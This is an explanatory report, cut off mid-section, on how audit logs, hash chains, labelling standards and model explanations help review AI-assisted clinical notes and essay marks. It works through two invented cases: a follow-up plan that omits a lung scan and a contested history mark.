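# Audit logs and explanations for AI-assisted decisions in clinics and classrooms

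## AI-assisted decisions and the questions asked about them afterwards

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after an AI system has drafted or suggested part of it. In clinics and schools, that system is often a language model, a program trained on text that generates new text in response to the text it receives. For example, a doctor signs a visit note that a model drafted, or a teacher enters a mark that a model proposed. If the decision later looks wrong, the patient or student will want to know what happened and why, and a court or regulator may ask as well.

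A hospital or school can answer with records, explanations, or both. The basic record is the audit log, a time-stamped list of events, such as a request to a model, its output and what the user did with it. An explanation is an account of why the model produced a particular output. Software writes the log as each event happens. Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are written after the output, often by the model itself.

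### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is all the text a model receives for one request, and the user may have typed very little of it. When a doctor clicks a button to draft a note, the prompt can include hidden instructions from the software's maker, a transcript of the visit, and documents that a search step pulled from the patient's record.

The model handles this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a probability of coming next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. For a prompt *x*, the probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

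P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the ones before it, so one randomly chosen early token can affect everything after it. Suppose a model drafting a follow-up plan has a 0.6 probability of opening with blood pressure and a 0.3 probability of opening with a scan (these numbers are invented). Most drafts will open with blood pressure, and some of those may never mention the scan.

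A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software takes the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt can give different outputs, as Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator. Providers, the organisations that supply AI systems, also update their models, sometimes without announcing it. The result of rerunning a request a year later is therefore weak evidence of what happened the first time.

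Many current models work through a problem in a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. They then generate the visible reply from both the prompt and the trace. Some providers withhold the trace and return a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. The reply may also include a self-explanation, which is the model's statement of why it gave its answer. The model generates this statement token by token, just as it generates the rest of the reply.

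### What clinics use language models for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked physicians in the United States which uses of AI they had brought into their practice. The survey ran in January and February 2026. Of the 1,692 physicians who took part, 1,342 answered this question, which the Association had also asked in 2024.

| Use of AI in the practice | 2024 | 2026 |
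|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and the categories are too broad to show how many doctors let a model draft a follow-up plan. The Association's headline figure for physicians who use AI at work is over 80%, but in the detailed results about 72% reported at least one use, and a further 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Doctors in that 9% would struggle to say afterwards whether AI had any part in a given decision.

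Visit notes are the most settled clinical use. An "ambient scribe" listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a quality improvement study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation and produced longer notes. A longer draft gives the doctor more text to check. Draft replies to patients are similar, in that a clinician sends the message under their own name. Diagnostic and treatment suggestions go further because the model proposes part of the medical judgement. In practice these uses overlap, because a "suggested plan" at the end of a visit note is a treatment suggestion however the product is labelled.

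### What schools use them for

*Generative AI* (2026), which sets out safety standards for school products by England's Department for Education, lists the uses that suppliers should declare. These include marking student work and giving feedback, guiding a learner through a task as a tutor or chatbot, and helping writers with citation and plagiarism checks.

For marking, the model typically receives the essay and the mark scheme and returns a number, comments, or both. In England, Ofqual's rules forbid using AI as the sole means of setting a student's mark, as Williamson explains, though the regulator encourages work on AI as a check on human markers. Some other places have stricter rules. In March, New York City Public Schools (2026) listed grading as a prohibited use of AI, and Utah passed a law this year that bars schools from grading student work with AI, as Klein reported in *New York,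 Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026).

Misconduct checks come in two types. Plagiarism software points to a matching source, which the student can look up and dispute. A detector of AI-written text estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay, and there is usually no original to compare the essay with.

Students encounter AI most directly in tutoring, and in autumn 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States cut this use back. New York barred students up to 8th grade from using generative AI for one school year, which affects nearly 600,000 children (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Under the same policy, at most 50,000 high school students may join pilots of five tools, such as Edia, a step-by-step maths coach that each student may use for up to 20 minutes a week. Los Angeles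 went further and suspended generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). K-12 Dive reports that students there aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after completing a course in digital citizenship.

New York's teachers are still allowed to use AI to plan lessons and handle operational tasks, so students may work from materials produced partly by a model they are not allowed to use. Students who do have access may use it little. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* cites two randomised trials of AI tutoring in which 40% to 47% of students never used the platform.

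### Two running cases

Both following cases are invented. The first is adapted from a scenario in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). In that scenario, a health system's safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results and finds that an AI assistant drafted many of the visit notes.

**The missing scan.** A 58-year-old patient sees a primary care doctor about high blood pressure. Two weeks earlier, a chest scan in another department had shown a 7-millimetre nodule in the right lung, and the radiologist's report, which is in the patient's record, recommends a repeat scan in six months. The clinic's AI assistant drafts the visit note and a follow-up plan. The plan includes a new drug dose, home blood pressure readings, a blood test in three months and a return visit in six, but not the repeat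 scan. The doctor corrects the dose and signs. Fourteen months later, a scan for an unrelated complaint shows that the nodule has doubled in width, and the patient asks the clinic how this happened.

**The contested mark.** A 17-year-old submits a history essay that counts towards a final grade. It is marked out of 20, with 6 marks for knowledge, 8 for argument and 6 for use of evidence. A language model suggests 4, 4 and 3, a total of 11, with a short rationale that the essay is well informed but describes more than it argues and never weighs the opposing view. The teacher, who has thirty essays to return, confirms the 11. The student appeals, pointing to a paragraph on the third page that does weigh the opposing view.

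### Four different questions

"Why did this happen?" sounds like a single question. The patient and the student could each mean any of four things by it:

- What happened?
- What caused the output?
- Was the output right?
- Who answers for it?

A complete audit log establishes **what happened**. The clinic's log would show the version of the assistant, the full prompt with the radiologist's report in it, the draft without the scan, the doctor's one edit, and the signature 50 seconds after the draft appeared. It would not show why a model that had received the report produced a plan without the scan, or whether the omission was a mistake. If older images showed that the nodule had been the same size for years, a repeat scan might have been unnecessary. A complete log for the student would confirm that the whole essay went in and that 11 came out, but would leave the same kinds of questions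 unanswered.

A single log entry also leaves out the history behind the event. Ojewale and colleagues point out that the safety office in their scenario would need to know how the assistant's settings had changed over time, and who approved expanding its use beyond a few early adopters. An audit trail includes this history, linking logged events to model versions, settings, tests and the people who approved them. They write that in many organisations these records are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

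**What caused the output** is a harder question, and explanations are used to answer it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what drove the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The rationale for the 11 is plausible to a reader who hasn't checked the third page, but it could be quite unfaithful. Perhaps the essay's length or spelling lowered the mark, and the model then produced the sort of comment that usually accompanies an 11. Williamson notes that, without further evidence, nobody could rule out that a system had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. Williamson also cites Naismith and colleagues, who studied GPT-4 as a marker and warned against treating its rationales as insight into how it had arrived at its ratings.

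One way to investigate a cause is to test a counterfactual, a version of the case with one or more details changed. The school could delete the disputed paragraph and check whether the model still suggests 11, running each version several times because sampling can change the output. If the suggestion never changes, the paragraph probably had little effect on it.

A complete account of what caused an error can still leave open who is at fault. Suppose the clinic's log had shown instead that the radiologist's report never reached the model, and engineers traced this to a search step that ranked documents by their similarity to the topic of the visit. A report on a lung nodule would rank low in a visit about blood pressure. This would fully explain the omission, but the fault could still lie with the company that designed the search, the clinic that switched it on, or the doctor who signed.

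People can often judge **whether the output was right** without knowing anything about the model. A justification consists of reasons or evidence that support a conclusion and can be checked without knowing how the conclusion was reached. For example, a second doctor can use the radiologist's report and the clinical guideline to work out whether the plan needed a repeat scan, and a second examiner can mark the essay from the mark scheme without seeing the first mark.

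If the second examiner also arrives at 11, the mark has good support, even though the rationale was wrong about the third page and even if the model responded to spelling. This student has lost nothing, but the school still has reason to examine the model, because students with weak spelling and strong arguments may have lost marks. If the second examiner gives 14, the student has a strong but not conclusive case, because trained markers also disagree about essays. Williamson relays a caution from the testing organisation ETS that a gap between two human markers reflects their individual judgement, whereas a gap between a human and a machine may also include a systematic difference that recurs across many scripts.

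**Who answers for a decision** depends on rules and roles, and may be clear before anyone opens a log. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. NCFE, in *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, tells assessors that they remain fully accountable for their marks when they use AI to help. Under rules like these, the teacher answers for the mark of 11. The student can know this from the first day of the appeal without knowing whether the mark was fair.

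Holding the person who signs responsible assumes that this person really checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Agreement alone is not evidence of this bias, since a teacher who read the whole essay and would have given 11 anyway has done the job properly. The plan with the missing scan is harder to check than the contested mark, because all four items in it were sensible and the doctor had to notice what was left out.

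The doctor's signature also doesn't settle what everyone else is responsible for. In the scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, the assistant is officially a documentation aid and clinicians are responsible for verifying its text, but the vendor trained it and the health system's committee approved it. The provider and the deployer (the hospital, school or exam board that uses the system) thus both made choices that the doctor could not see. Laws on recording and explaining decisions divide the duties between provider and deployer in different ways. Physicians seem well aware that responsibility is unsettled. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would raise their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other action.

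## What an audit log of AI use can record

Hospitals and schools kept logs long before they used language models. A health-record system logs who opened which patient's record and when, and a learning platform logs when a student signed in and handed in an essay. Neither log includes what anyone asked a model or what it replied. In the case of the missing scan, the access log would show that the doctor opened the record, edited the note and signed it. The log might look much the same if the doctor had typed every word of the note.

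*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in patient care and proposed one called MedLog.

### MedLog's nine fields

MedLog's basic idea comes from syslog, the protocol that computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. The software creates one record each time it calls a model. One click on "draft note" might set off a search, a summary and a plan, which could produce three records. These share an identifier, so a reviewer can put them back in order.

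Each record has nine fields:

1. Header: the time of the call, the server, and an identifier for the event.
2. Model: the name and version, with a link to the model card, a document that describes the model's intended use, test results and known limits.
3. User: the software process that made the call and, where possible, the person who started it.
4. Target: the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output.
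5. Inputs: for a language model, the prompt. Large items such as scans can stay where they are, and the record then holds an identifier for finding them.
6. Artifacts: material the system generated or fetched on the way to its answer, such as search results, confidence scores or a reasoning trace. This field is optional.
7. Outputs: what the clinician or patient received.
8. Outcomes: what happened next, such as whether the doctor ordered a suggested test and how the patient fared.
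9. Feedback: users' ratings and comments.

The software sends the first five fields when the call to the model begins, and later messages add the rest under the same identifier. A record therefore exists even if the model fails halfway, and staff can add an outcome long afterwards. For the patient with the lung nodule, the relevant outcome came fourteen months after the draft.

Outcomes are also the hardest field to fill. The result may be in another hospital's system, and a doctor who follows the model's suggestion may have other reasons for doing so. Noori and colleagues advise hospitals to record how strongly each output is linked to the outcome.

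Noori and colleagues estimate that full records take up gigabytes to terabytes per hospital per day, so MedLog also allows compact records, with detailed traces for only some calls.

### What the four deployments revealed

A later revision of the paper reports four deployments, on very different scales:

| Place | What the model did | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
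| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about sepsis care for a quality report | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Only San Diego used a language model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, read patients' notes and answered up to 17 questions about each case. The system generated seven answers at a time and used the majority answer. The log kept the individual answers, so the researchers could measure how often they agreed. Average agreement was 95.4%. It was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which the model had to infer from free text. For 36.6% of patients, the answers conflicted at least once on whether a note showed that the patient had already been discharged.

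Seven identical answers can all be wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A school could still use the same method. If the marking software had generated and logged seven marks for the history essay, the student would know whether it consistently gave 11 or whether its marks ranged from 9 to 14.

The Bern log revealed a more dangerous fault in the model used there, BEACON, which relied partly on how recently staff had tested the patient's blood. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, its average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken a falling score as good news when it fell because nobody had tested the patient lately. Researchers had looked for this effect during development and found little, but they had excluded the periods with missing measurements, where it was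 strongest.

BEACON's log also showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are usually at the bedside. The hospital now withholds those alarms. Staff ordered blood tests within four hours after 74% of the other alarms, against 60% in comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but Noori and colleagues note that the doctors could have noticed the same decline independently.

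In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. The model also became worse during severe weather at distinguishing patients who were likely to miss appointments from those who were likely to attend.

The Vietnamese system kept raising alerts while patients were recovering, possibly because few recovering patients were in its training data. It created a log record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%. The log therefore left out low-risk predictions, which a reviewer would need to study missed cases.

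These results are good evidence that logs can reveal patterns across thousands of cases, but weaker evidence that MedLog could settle a dispute about a single note. None of the four systems drafted notes or care plans, and Noori and colleagues call for work to demonstrate the protocol on generative AI.

### The HL7 guide: labels that travel with the data

A MedLog record normally stays in the hospital's own log, separate from the medical record. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* instead attaches information about AI to the clinical data, so the next clinic can see it too. HL7 is the standards organisation behind FHIR, a format that health-record systems use to exchange data. FHIR divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a lab result or a care plan.

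The version that HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026 describes four levels of detail:

- AI use: a tag on a resource, or on part of one, shows that AI influenced it. The code is AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted".
- Model: the name and version, what data the developer trained it on, and whether the same input always gives the same output.
- Data sources: the prompt, the patient data, and reference material such as clinical guidelines.
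- Process: the people and machines involved, and the role of each.

HL7's most detailed example, which resembles the case of the missing scan, names an AI system as the author of a care plan and a human as the verifier. It lists the prompt, a patient summary and a lab result among the inputs. With a record like this, a reviewer could check whether the inputs included the radiologist's report. HL7 cautions that this much detail may be hard to justify once a model is past its early use.

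A reviewer would learn much less from a tag alone, because it doesn't show how much of the plan the AI wrote or whether the doctor checked it. A tag also has to be attached to something in the record, so it can't mark a scan that was omitted.

HL7 has since reduced the guide's four levels to two, in its working draft of 22 November 2026. The draft requires a label, previously called a tag, on every AI-influenced resource. The other details go into an optional provenance record, which shows where the data came from and who or what changed it. Software must not treat a resource as free of AI influence just because it has no provenance record.

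The label is only a declaration by the system that produced the data. Detecting AI use is outside the scope of HL7's guide, so a plan from software that doesn't follow the guide will have no label, even if AI wrote all of it.

The guide was still unofficial in late November 2026. The working draft is named "1.0.0 - STU 1" (STU means "standard for trial use"), but HL7 states on it that it is not an authorised publication. Hospitals that adopt the guide now are using a text that may still change.

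In Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a set of notes from an August meeting, the engineer Malte Sussdorff described a system based on the guide that about ten doctors use in two German practices. The software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, and passes the text to a language model, which suggests entries for the patient's record. Once the doctor approves them, the software saves them with a provenance record. The guide doesn't yet explain how to document a chain of models like this one, so Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately, with its own provenance.

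One purpose of this labelling, according to the same notes, is to find affected data after someone discovers a faulty model or prompt. If the clinic learned that one version of its assistant tended to omit repeat scans, it could search for every other plan that version had drafted. That search could matter more to other patients with nodules than an explanation of the first error.

### Adding versions, settings and approvals

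In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, the audit trail records approvals and changes to versions and settings in the same sequence as technical events. The software logs an event when an engineer changes the hidden instructions or the search settings. When a committee approves wider use, a person logs the approval, along with the decision owner's name, the reasons and any conditions.

The design has two other kinds of human entry. A waiver records permission to depart from a normal control, within a stated period or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. All events use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can retrieve the full history of one system. An industry could also set rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment, and software could then flag any deployment without one.

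Suppose the clinic's audit trail shows that, six weeks before the visit, an engineer edited the AI's hidden instructions and deleted a line that asked for recommendations from recent scans. That would be a strong lead on why the repeat scan was omitted. The clinic could restore the line and run the prompt several times to see whether the repeat scan reappeared. Without that test, it would know only that the deletion came before the omission. Ojewale and colleagues say that their own design establishes the order of events but can't show that one caused another.

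They also published a small open-source library that implements part of the design. The paper reports no trial of it in a hospital, so it is unknown how much work it would save a safety office.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log is poor evidence in a dispute if the organisation under investigation can edit it without being detected. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link the entries in a hash chain.

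A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Their library uses a function called SHA-256, which is meant to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same hash. Each entry stores its own hash, which the software computes from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before:

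hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has nothing before it, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

Here is a three-entry log for the missing scan. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters (real ones have 64).

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, clinic requests a plan | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:42:19, model returns a plan without a repeat scan | 7c1e | b40a |
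| 3 | 10:43:09, doctor signs | b40a | 29f3 |

Now suppose someone edits entry 2 so that the draft appears to include the scan.

1. The auditor's software recomputes the hash of entry 1, gets 7c1e, and moves on.
2. It recomputes the hash of entry 2 from the altered text and gets e85d. The log says b40a, so the check fails.
3. A more careful forger would also replace b40a with e85d. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would still give b40a as the previous hash, so the check would fail there.
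4. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash too, which breaks the link to the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who changes one entry has to rebuild every later entry to hide the change. Someone with full control of the file can do this quickly, and the rebuilt chain will pass the check. They could also delete the newest entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short, but for deletions at the end this is true only if the auditor knows the correct last hash from another source.

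For stronger protection, they suggest that each organisation sign its entries with a secret cryptographic key, which stops anyone without the key from rebuilding them. They also suggest storing hashes with an outside timestamping service. If the clinic had sent the last hash of each day to such a service, a later forgery would not match the outside copy.

None of this proves that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the first entry names the wrong doctor, or leaves the radiologist's report out of the logged prompt, the chain will preserve the error. The chain also can't reveal a request that was never logged.

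Logging hashes instead of text can also leave gaps in the record. To protect privacy, the library's component for live systems logs hashes of requests and responses, with at most a short preview. A clinic that kept only the hash of a prompt could not tell whether the prompt had included the radiologist's report. If the clinic had also stored the prompt somewhere safer, the hash would help confirm that the stored copy matched the original.

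### Records in the classroom

In its product safety standards for generative AI, England's Department for Education asks suppliers of tools that students use to record prompts and responses. The tools should also log how long each student uses them and alert a supervisor when a student looks for harmful content.

Since an update in January 2026, the Department for Education has also expected such tools to track "cognitive offloading", which is when a student gets the system to do the thinking. Its examples are events that software can count:

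- clicking a button to reveal a full solution
- pasting text into an answer box
- accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills most of the answer
- choosing an option such as "complete this for me"

Teachers should receive reports on how often this happens and how much personal or emotional information a student shares with the tool, but the reports should not show the content. If a teacher lets a student continue past a hard time limit, the tool should record the teacher's reason. That record is a small example of a human entry in an audit trail.

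These logging standards largely don't cover marking tools. The section applies to learner-facing products and names uses such as tutoring, chatbots and writing aids, but not assessment. The list isn't exhaustive, so a tool that sends marks and comments straight to students might be covered. The tool in the contested case, which only the teacher sees, probably isn't. For teacher-facing products, the department asks for a complaints process and decision-making that users can understand, but it doesn't specify a log of individual marks. A school could therefore follow the standards and have a better record of a student's chat with a tutoring bot than of how the student got a grade.

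An essay's version history often gives schools another record of a student's use of AI. Online word processors save earlier versions of a document with the time of each change and the account that made it. This history can show whether an essay grew over six evenings, with sentences moved and rewritten, or whether 900 words appeared at once.

The history shows when text entered the document, but usually not where it came from. The 900 words might have come from a chatbot, or from a draft the student wrote in another program. If a student retypes a chatbot's answer, the history will show typing rather than a paste. The history is much stronger evidence if the school can compare it with a log of prompts and responses. If a pasted paragraph matches a reply that the school's chatbot gave two minutes earlier, its origin is fairly clear.

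Version history can help students too. The student with the contested mark could use it to show that the paragraph weighing the opposing view was in the essay before the deadline.

### A full entry for each case

The following invented entries use MedLog's nine fields, plus two rows for the audit trail and the hashes. The last column shows which of the four questions each row helps answer: what happened, what caused the output, whether it was right, and who is accountable for it.

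**The missing scan**

| Field | Entry | Helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 5512; request on 14 May 2025 at 10:42:07, draft at 10:42:19 | What happened |
| Model | Visit assistant 3.2; underlying model and version; temperature 0.7; link to model card | Cause; who answers |
| User | Note-drafting service, started by the patient's doctor (staff number) | Who answers |
| Target | The patient's record number | What happened |
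| Inputs | Hidden instructions, version 8; transcript of the visit; drug list; blood results; radiologist's report of 30 April, recommending a repeat scan in six months | What happened; cause; whether right |
| Artifacts | Nine retrieved documents in rank order, with the radiologist's report last; no reasoning trace, because the provider withholds it | Cause |
| Outputs | Draft note; plan with a new drug dose, home blood pressure readings, a blood test in three months and a visit in six | What happened; whether right |
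| Outcomes | Doctor corrected the dose and signed at 10:43:09; no repeat scan ordered. Added in July 2026: nodule has doubled in width | What happened; who answers |
| Feedback | None | |
| Audit trail | Committee's approval for primary care, on condition that doctors check every draft; history of changes to the instructions | Cause; who answers |
| Hashes | 7c1e (request), b40a (draft), 29f3 (signature), 5d60 (outcome added in 2026) | Whether anyone has altered the record |

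Staff can't write the outcome from 2026 into an old entry without breaking the hash chain, so they add a new entry with its own hash and the same event number.

To judge whether the plan was wrong on the day the doctor signed it, a second doctor needs the inputs, which record what the clinic knew at the time. The nodule's growth doesn't answer that question. The inputs also rule out the explanation that the report never reached the model. The report ranked last in the search results, which may have affected the output, but the clinic would have to rerun the prompt with the documents in a different order to find out.

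**The contested mark**

| Field | Entry | Helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 0871; request on 9 March 2026 at 21:14:30, suggestion at 21:14:52 | What happened |
| Model | Essay marker 1.4; underlying model and version; temperature 0; link to model card | Cause; who answers |
| User | Marking service, started by the teacher (staff number) | Who answers |
| Target | Student number; history essay | What happened |
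| Inputs | Hidden instructions, version 5; mark scheme; complete essay, including the disputed paragraph on the third page | What happened; cause; whether right |
| Artifacts | One set of marks generated; no confidence scores kept | Cause |
| Outputs | Knowledge 4 out of 6, argument 4 out of 8, evidence 3 out of 6, total 11; rationale that the essay never weighs the opposing view | What happened; whether right |
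| Outcomes | Teacher confirmed 11 at 21:17:05. Added on 2 April: student appeals | What happened; who answers |
| Feedback | Added on 3 April: teacher reports that the rationale is wrong about the third page | Whether right |
| Audit trail | School's approval of the tool, on condition that teachers read every essay themselves | Who answers |
| Hashes | One for each message in the record | Whether anyone has altered the record |

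The student can see from the log that the third page reached the model. The teacher confirmed the mark just over two minutes after the suggestion appeared. That is too little time to read a long essay carefully, but the teacher may already have read it on paper that afternoon. For a second marking, the school can take the essay and the mark scheme from the logged inputs.

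## What an audit log leaves out

In the log entry for the missing scan, the reasoning trace field is empty because the provider withholds the trace. Other gaps are harder to notice. The entry doesn't show whether the doctor also asked a chatbot on a phone about the patient, or how much of the draft the doctor read in the 50 seconds before signing.

### The reasoning trace

Many AI products for clinics and schools send each request to a provider's API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. The log can then include only what the API returns.

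No setting on Anthropic's API returns the raw reasoning trace of a Claude model, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer guide. By default, the newest models return an empty field where the reasoning would be, plus an encrypted copy of the full text. A developer can request a summary in that field, but a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the visible reply may not work either, because several models can refuse such requests.

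OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the GPT models it hosts, and returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. It does report the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which a model asked for a joke produced 148 tokens, 128 of them hidden reasoning. A clinic's log could therefore show that a model reasoned at length about a follow-up plan without showing whether it considered the nodule.

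Summaries can also be missing. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on several GPT-5 models. Another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes missing summaries on an older model as known behaviour, particularly when the request lets the model use tools. A clinic that never checks its log might not notice the missing summaries until a patient complains.

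The encrypted copy of a model's reasoning lets the model resume that reasoning later in a conversation. The customer's software sends the copy back, and the provider's server decrypts it. A clinic could archive these copies, but it couldn't read them, and they stop being useful as models change. OpenAI's API discards old reasoning when a customer switches to a different family of models. OpenAI's 2025 guide says that, for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data, the server decrypts the reasoning only in memory and then discards it. Such a clinic has no copy left unless its own software saved the encrypted one.

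Open-weight models avoid this problem. The maker publishes the trained model, so a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep everything it generates. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight and give the full trace (OpenAI, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, 2025). OpenAI advises developers not to show this trace to end users, since it may contain harmful text or reveal hidden instructions, but a hospital could still save it in a restricted log. The hospital's software has to save each trace as it arrives, because the standard way of continuing a conversation drops most earlier traces.

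Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an arrangement much like Anthropic's, so the main options are as follows:

| Model | Reasoning the customer can read | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, newest models | None by default; summary on request | Yes |
| GPT, hosted by the provider | None by default; summary on request | By default, when the provider does not store the response |
| Gemini | Summary, depending on the settings; may be empty | Yes |
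| gpt-oss, run by the hospital | Full trace | Not needed |

How much the clinic loses without the full trace depends on what the trace contained. A line such as "the lung nodule is radiology's responsibility, leave it out" would give engineers something specific to test, but a summary might drop it as one detail among many. Even the full trace would be a lead rather than proof, because the written steps may not have determined the answer.

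### Running the same request again

A reviewer who can't see how the model reached an output might try to reproduce it. For the contested mark, the school has the whole prompt, and the log gives a temperature of zero, the least random setting. Rerunning the same essay should therefore give 11 every time, but in practice the mark might still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this variation to the way servers do arithmetic.

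Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision. They round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230. Adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches. The batch size affects how the processor splits up its additions, and therefore their order. Since busier servers can run different batch sizes, a school's result can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the reply.

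Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, in Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in 8.

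Many differences between runs will be harmless, but a single token can separate a mark of 11 from a 12. If the model strongly favoured 11, rounding is unlikely to change the mark, but if it favoured 11 only slightly, rounding could. Reasoning models have more chances to diverge before they reach the mark. OpenAI estimates that their hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

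Making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes the problem. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were identical. But the fix slowed processing. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the approach. Results can still change with different hardware or software versions, so a hospital that wants exact reruns would need to log those versions too.

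Customers who use a provider's API depend on the provider to apply such a fix, and they may not be able to set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default, and in the API version dated 21 October 2026, every model returns an error if a request sets any temperature, including the default. If the school took a request it had logged in the spring and sent it unchanged to Claude Opus 5.5 today, it would get an error message instead of a mark.

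Model changes are a bigger obstacle for the clinic, whose draft was fourteen months old when the patient complained. The clinic can't rerun the request if the provider has withdrawn the model. If the provider has updated the model under the same name, a rerun will test a different version. Even if the new version includes the repeat scan, that won't explain why the old one left it out. A clinic that ran an open-weight model could have kept a copy of the exact files.

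### Use outside the logged system

Even a perfect log covers only the software connected to it. Suppose the teacher had pasted the essay into a chatbot on a personal account, read the suggested mark, and typed 11 into the school's system. The log would show a mark entered by a teacher, with no sign of AI. Similarly, a clinic's log would not show that a doctor had asked a phone app whether a 7-millimetre nodule needed another scan.

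Approved tools can also leave gaps. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, cites a comparison in which most of the tools required users to copy the note and paste it into the patient's record. The pasted text doesn't include the prompt or model version that produced it. The vendor may have that information, but the clinic would have to match the vendor's record to its own note, perhaps by time and wording.

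Hospitals and schools can't use their own logs to measure how much staff use unapproved AI tools, because the logs don't include that use. They could ask staff, but some may not know which tools are approved. In the American Medical Association's survey, for example, some physicians were unsure what their practice offered. Other staff may know but be reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

Other records help a little. A school's network logs might show that a laptop connected to a chatbot's website at 9 p.m., but encryption normally hides what the teacher typed, and a phone on mobile data bypasses the school's network. The fullest record is probably the chat history in the teacher's own account, which the teacher can delete.

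Banning a use doesn't remove this gap and could widen it. New York City's schools prohibit grading with AI, so a teacher there who does it anyway has a good reason to use a personal account. Similarly, a doctor who has pasted a patient's history into an unapproved chatbot may have broken privacy rules and would not want to mention it in the notes. Offering staff an approved tool that is quick to open seems more likely to bring this use into the log, though some staff will still use other tools.

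For these reasons, a log is much better evidence that somebody used AI than that nobody did. A student who suspects that a chatbot marked an essay can't rule that out just because the school's log has no record of it.

### The recording behind the note

Some material is in the logged system at first but is deleted later. An AI scribe, for example, starts with a recording of the visit, which software turns into a transcript and then a note. Once someone deletes the recording, the transcript is only a partial substitute, because software wrote it too and nobody can check it against what people said.

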